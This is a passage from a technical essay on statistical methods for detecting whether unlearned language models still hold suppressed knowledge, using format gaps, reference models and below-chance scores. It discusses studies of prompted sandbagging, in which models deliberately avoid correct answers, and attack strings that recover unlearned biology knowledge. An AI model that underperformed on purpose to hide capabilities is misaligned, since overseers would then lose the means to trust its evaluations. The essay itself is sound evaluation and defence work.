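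If the questions in each format test different facts, a gap in scores between formats may only mean that one set of questions is easier. The WMDP-Bio subsets that O'Brien and colleagues used have this problem, because the multiple-choice and cloze sets only partly overlap. The outsider should keep only the questions that work in both formats.

Even a matched set of questions can mislead if harmless texts also contain the answers. To check for this in MUSE, an unlearning benchmark built from news articles and books, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, used software to extract facts from the texts to forget and the texts to keep. About a third of the facts in the forget set (32% for news, 34% for books) also appeared in the texts to keep. A model should still know those facts after unlearning, but leaving them in the test raised the ROUGE score, used here to measure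 leakage, from 19.7% to 26.1%. Similarly, a filtered model may know the answer to a WMDP-Bio question from an ordinary textbook.

Shortcuts can produce a gap between formats even in a model that knows nothing about the subject. Such a model might score 35% on multiple choice by using clues in the options, and 25% on cloze. Subtracting chance from both scores still leaves a ten-point gap, which comes entirely from guessing. Subtracting the gap measured in a reference model that was never trained on the subject removes this effect, but only if the two models guess equally well. They may not, because circuit-breaking can destroy a model's ability to guess.

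The reference model also has to be about as capable as the tested model, because the gap between multiple-choice and cloze scores tends to be wider in more capable models. Two models of very different ability can therefore differ greatly in this gap even if neither is suppressing knowledge.

Finally, some models are bad at answering with letters. They would score lower on multiple choice in history and geology too, which a tester who looked only at biology would miss. It is harder to find subjects that the model knows as well as the suspect subject, because the tester doubts the model's own scores. One solution is to choose subjects on which an ordinary model of similar size scores about the same as it does on the suspect subject, in both formats.

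### Measuring the gap difference

The outsider can combine the four scores into one number, the gap difference:

$$D = (a_1 - a_2)_{\text{tested}} - (a_1 - a_2)_{\text{reference}}$$

Here *a*₁ is accuracy on multiple choice and *a*₂ is accuracy on cloze. Chance is 25% in both formats, so it cancels. If the tested model scores 30% and 40%, and the reference scores 35% and 25%, then

$$D = (30 - 40) - (35 - 25) = -20 \text{ points}$$

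Some of this could be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy *a* on *n* questions as the square root of *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*. If the four scores are independent, their variances add up. With 800 questions,

$$\text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 0.24 + 0.2275 + 0.1875}{800}} \approx 0.033$$

or 3.3 points. *D* is then about six standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −26 to −14. With 100 questions, the number MUSE uses to test each collection of texts, the standard error would be 9.3 points and the same *D* would be only just convincing.

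The four scores aren't independent, since both models answer the same questions in both formats. A better way to estimate the standard error is to calculate the gap difference for each question and divide the standard deviation of those values by the square root of *n*. If some questions are easy for both models in both formats, much of that shared variation cancels. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of scores, for example, the standard error falls from 3.3 to 2.8 points. Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison wherever possible, because it requires nothing extra.

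Related questions have the opposite effect. Suppose the 800 questions are 200 facts in four wordings each. If the model always gets all four wordings right or all four wrong, the test contains only 200 independent results and the standard error doubles to 6.6 points. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question with all its paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the true standard error would be between 5.5 and 8.2 points, and *D* would be roughly two and a half to three and a half standard errors from zero.

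*D* also doesn't show where the difference comes from. A model that knows no more than the reference but has lost its ability to guess, and so scores 25% in both formats, has a *D* of −10. That is half the value in the example, although the model has no hidden knowledge. A model that scores 50% on multiple choice and 40% on cloze clearly knows far more than the reference, but its *D* is zero.

The outsider should therefore also report the two comparisons that make up *D*. In the example, the tested model is 15 points above the reference on cloze and 5 points below it on multiple choice. The 15-point lead is the evidence of knowledge, and at 6.5 standard errors it is very unlikely to be luck. The 5-point shortfall suggests that something interferes with multiple choice, but it is only about two standard errors from zero.

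### How often does such a gap appear without suppression?

A *D* six standard errors from zero shows that the two models differ, but not that suppression caused the difference, because two models with nothing suppressed can also differ.

Suppose the outsider starts with a 20% probability that the model has suppressed knowledge, and that 30% of models with suppressed knowledge have a *D* of −20 or lower. If this model has such a *D*, the updated probability under Bayes' rule depends on how many models without suppressed knowledge also have one. All the numbers in this table are invented.

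| Share of other models with such a gap | The odds of suppression grow by a factor of | Probability of suppression after seeing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 88% |
| 5% | 6 | 60% |
| 15% | 2 | 33% |
| 30% | 1 | 20% |

The model's scores are identical in every row, so measuring *D* more precisely wouldn't help the outsider choose between the rows. Choosing between them requires measurements of other models.

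Showing that models never trained on the material rarely do better on cloze than on multiple choice takes many such models. If a share *f* of them do better on cloze, the chance that none of *n* independent models does is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. O'Brien and colleagues trained four filtered models, and all four did better on multiple choice. But even if 53% of such models did better on cloze, a sample of four would include none of them about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same 95% confidence would take about 300 models.

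Skow and colleagues come closest to that number, with 103 never-trained references. If none of 103 independent models showed a given gap, the true rate would probably be below 3%. But their references come from only three model families, so they are far from independent. A tester with several references also needs a statistical method that compares more than two models at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) provides one, which reduces to Miller's paired comparison when there are only two models.

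The outsider can estimate the rate with less work by calculating *D* for the same two models on law, astronomy, cooking and forty other subjects that nobody targeted. If *D* reaches −20 on none of them, such gaps are probably rare for this pair of models. If *D* reaches −20 on six of them, the gap in biology is weak evidence.

### Scores below chance

A model that knows nothing about a question can't tell the right option from the wrong ones, so it can't reliably avoid the right one. A score clearly below chance therefore seems to require knowledge.

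Psychologists have long used this reasoning on people. According to *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018), testers first used it on people who claimed hearing problems and later on suspects who said they couldn't remember a crime. The suspect answers questions about the crime, each with one right and one equally plausible wrong answer. Someone with no memory of the crime should get about half right. The usual interpretation of a much lower score, according to *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia*, is that the person knows the right answers and chooses not to give them.

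Jelicic describes a man who had killed his girlfriend and said he remembered nothing about it. Investigators wrote 25 two-option questions from the forensic evidence and gave them to ten psychologists who did not know the case. The psychologists' answers showed that five questions had one option more plausible than the other, so the investigators dropped those. The man got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong, and someone guessing would do at least that badly 5.8% of the time. Jelicic concludes there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine.

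That conclusion doesn't follow. The 5.8% is the probability of such a score given real amnesia, and the court needed the probability of real amnesia given the score. Suppose half of those who fake amnesia would score this low. If half of all such suspects are faking, the man's amnesia had about a 10% chance of being genuine. If only one in ten is faking, the chance was about 50%. (Jelicic did have other evidence, including a questionnaire on which the man reported many implausible symptoms.)

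The rates for people are roughly known. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that laboratory tests of this kind catch 40% to 60% of fakers and clear about 95% of honest people. A low score therefore multiplies the odds of faking by roughly 8 to 12. Many fakers escape because they realize that a low score would expose them. About 45% to 50% deliberately mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

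Nobody has comparable rates for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the idea on three small models, with 500 questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10%. When told to underperform, the models didn't score significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by favoring the letters E and F, which made up 58% of its answers. Its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions where E was correct.

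The two models that had not followed the instruction could avoid right answers when asked more clearly, for the option least likely to be correct. One then scored between 2% and 12% and the other between 3% and 8%. So a model can score below chance by using its knowledge to avoid the answer, but it can also suppress knowledge without scoring below chance. Cacioli studied models instructed to underperform, which is a different process from unlearning. Training that directly lowers the probability of right answers might well push a model below chance. This may have happened to the Llama-3 model that Paul and colleagues tested, which scored 13% on questions where guessing should give about 25%.

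Two causes other than suppression can push a score below chance. One is a preference for a particular letter. If a model always answers "A" and A is right in only 15% of the questions, it will score 15%. To correct for this, researchers can ask each question four times, with the right answer at a different letter each time. A model that always gives the same letter then scores exactly 25%. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) applies this kind of control in a follow-up to Cacioli's study.

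The other cause of below-chance scores is misleading options, which shuffling doesn't fix. A model that has only learned which cities are famous will choose Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia and offered Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra. Across many such questions, weak knowledge alone would put its score below the 25% expected from guessing.

Trying to remove shortcuts can even create this problem. The longest option is correct in about 586 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions. If those include all 405 of the easily guessed questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed, always choosing the longest option would score 21% on the remaining 868. The true figure is probably higher, but a model that relies on length could conceivably score below chance on those questions without knowing any biology.

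### Scores below the reference

Comparing the tested model with a reference model that was never trained on the relevant knowledge controls for misleading answer options, which should mislead the reference too. If the tested model still scores reliably lower than the reference, ignorance is a poor explanation, because an ignorant model of the same kind should score about as well.

Skow and colleagues found a case like this. They measured removal as 1 − *R*, where *R* is the residual access defined earlier, so 100% means the model matches the reference. Gradient difference reached 99.7% in the language used for unlearning. When both the question and the answer were in another language, it reached 110.5% on average, so the model assigned the correct answers a lower probability than a model that had never trained on them.

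The overshoot is small in absolute terms. Fine-tuning had raised the probability of answers in other languages by only about 0.09, so an extra 10.5% comes to roughly 0.01. Results also varied a lot between languages, and in the worst one about 26% of the learned knowledge was still accessible. A tester who looked only at the average would conclude that the unlearning had gone too far and miss the languages where it was incomplete.

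General damage could explain the overshoot without any stored knowledge. If gradient difference disrupts a model's Swahili, every Swahili answer becomes less likely, including the right ones. Skow and colleagues warn that a method can look effective because it makes the model forget too much and produce gibberish. A tester can check for this by asking about facts the model should have kept, in the same language and format. If the correct answers to those questions also became less likely than in the reference, the model has simply got worse at the language. If only the answers about the forgotten facts did, someone has almost certainly trained the model against them, though this still doesn't show that the knowledge survived.

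### When the test supplies the knowledge

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues that many tests of unlearning can also give a model the information they seem to find in it. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU, and fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also improved on questions about other invented authors, whom it had never trained on. Facts about one invented person can't reveal facts about another, so the model had presumably learned how such questions work or what their right answers tend to look like. A tester who trained an unlearned model this way might mistake the improvement for returning knowledge.

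Prompts can have the same effect. Some attacks search automatically for a string of tokens that raises a model's score when it stands in front of every question. Łucki and colleagues had raised an unlearned model to nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio with a string of 100 tokens. Feng and colleagues compared the information in those correct answers with the information that the string could hold. Choosing among four options takes two bits, and choosing a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15:

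$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad 100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

So the string has room for the answers, but that doesn't show that it contained them. The search used fewer than ten questions, and their answers amount to less than 20 bits, so they can't have supplied the answers to the other questions. Some information might have come from the original model, because the search also favored strings that kept the unlearned model's internal activations close to the original's.

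Feng and colleagues ran an experiment that is more convincing than the arithmetic. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it had overfitted to the answers, and used seven of the questions to search for a string that worked on it. They then gave the string to the ordinary model, which had not trained on the test, and its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Nobody had suppressed any knowledge in that model, so the gain of about 14 points can't be recovered knowledge. The string may have carried information about the answers, or it may have made the model better at guessing.

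This doesn't discredit every recovery. Feng and colleagues also cite a model that scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before RMU, 29.9% after it, and 62.4% after further training on five examples from the retain set. Five examples can't teach a model hundreds of facts about biology. They could restore its ability to guess the answers from the options, but even Llama 3.3 70B, a far larger model, scored only 55% that way. Most of that knowledge must have survived in the weights.

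They propose two principles for future tests. *Minimal information injection* means a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They suggest a fixed "injection budget" for anyone who tries to recover knowledge. *Downstream task awareness* means a test should reflect how people will use the model, so they recommend reporting results for several formats side by side.

By the first principle, multiple choice is an easy test because the options supply much of the information needed to answer. If Stephen King could have been born in any of a hundred years, naming the right one takes about 6.6 bits. Choosing from four years takes only two bits, so the list supplies the other 4.6. Any clues in the options supply more. Cloze doesn't show the model the list, but the tester still considers only those four years when marking the answer. Free generation supplies the least information,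 and a passage that contains the answer supplies all of it.

The second principle matters because real users seldom have four answer options to offer. With a string found by search, an unlearned model reached 53.9% accuracy when it chose a letter but 26.3% when it had to write its answer. The lower figure is more relevant to the risk that someone will ask the model for help. A tester who wants to know whether the knowledge is still stored should give more weight to the higher figure, but only after trying the same string on a reference model that was never trained on the material.

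Testing in several formats may not even settle which unlearning method works better. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest text that would make a model answer each of 100 questions correctly. When the model only had to choose a letter, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly. When it had to write the answer, RMU lowered the rate but NPO raised it above the original model's. They also divided the length of each answer by the length of the text needed to produce it. The median ratio fell from 2.50 to 1.58 with NPO and to 1.25 with RMU, so by this measure even NPO made the answers harder to draw out.

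### The patterns and their controls

The table applies to one subject in one model. "Tampering" means training that disrupts how the model handles a subject, whether or not the model had learned the facts.

| Pattern | Knowledge absent | Knowledge weak | Knowledge suppressed | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice well above cloze | Expected if the options give clues | Expected | Possible | A never-trained reference of similar ability |
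| Cloze well above multiple choice | Unlikely | Unlikely on knowledge questions | Possible if the options or letters trigger the suppression | Worked examples; both formats on other subjects |
| Recognizes answers but writes fluent wrong ones | Only by guessing | Expected | Possible | A reference; facts that are equally well known |
| Recognizes answers but refuses or writes nonsense | Only by guessing, after refusal training or tampering | Possible after refusal training or tampering | Expected after refusal training | The reference's recognition score; writing on other subjects |
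| Answers a description but not a question that names the subject | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected if the name triggers the suppression | Both wordings on similar subjects |
| Answers only in the wording of the original text | Unlikely | Expected | Possible | Other facts that appeared in only one text |
| Fails with the answer in a passage | Only with hard vocabulary or tampering | Only with hard vocabulary or tampering | Expected if scrambling covers the subject | Passages from another technical field |
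| Scores below chance | Only with letter bias, misleading options or tampering | The same causes | Possible | Shuffled options; a reference |
| Scores below the reference | Only after tampering or general damage | Only after tampering or general damage | Possible | Facts the model should have kept |
| Fails in every format, at the reference's level | Expected | Possible | Possible | Further training on unrelated text |

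Two patterns together can be much stronger evidence of suppression than either alone, provided they don't share some other cause. For example, a model that scores well above the reference on cloze questions but fails to use biology passages has shown both stored knowledge and interference. But if a model does badly on multiple choice and also writes the wrong letter when given a passage, it may just be bad at answering with letters, so the second failure adds very little evidence.

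### Working without a reference model

An outsider will often have no reference model, because training a large model without the material is too expensive. For some facts, an older model can serve as the reference. A model whose training data ends in 2023 can't have learned about an event in 2025, just as the original Llama-2 couldn't have learned about the fictitious authors in TOFU. This works for news and recent private details, but not for established biology. For biology, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released are a rough substitute, but only for models of about the same size.

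The outsider can also compare subjects within the suspect model, for example by subtracting the format gap in astronomy from the gap in virology. This removes the effect of any general weakness in answering by letter or in cloze format. It doesn't remove the effect of answer options that are more helpful in one subject than in the other, so the outsider should also test the model on the options without the questions.

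Question difficulty may also help. Orthey and colleagues describe research in which people's scores fell as the questions got harder, except among fakers, who scored below chance on the easy questions and closer to chance on the hard ones. An outsider could sort questions by how many ordinary models answer them correctly. Weak knowledge should mostly show on the easy questions, so it is a less likely explanation if a model scores no higher on facts that nearly every comparable model gets right than on obscure ones. But data filtering could also produce equal scores, so this test wouldn't separate suppression from absence.

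None of these comparisons measures how often a never-trained model would produce the same gap. Without that rate, the outsider can only give a range of probabilities, like the one in the earlier table, and say which assumption leads to which conclusion.

Failure in every format is also inconclusive. The RMU model that recovered after five examples had scored only 29.9% before them, and when Peleg and colleagues tested the JensUn++ model, its answers revealed almost nothing under any wording. If 95% of models without the knowledge and 40% of models with suppressed knowledge would fail every test, an outsider who began with even odds would still put the chance of suppression at about 30% after a model failed them all. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about memorization tests, where success is strong evidence that the information is present but failure is inconclusive. A suppression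 method that hid the knowledge in every format would raise the 40%, making failure even weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent.
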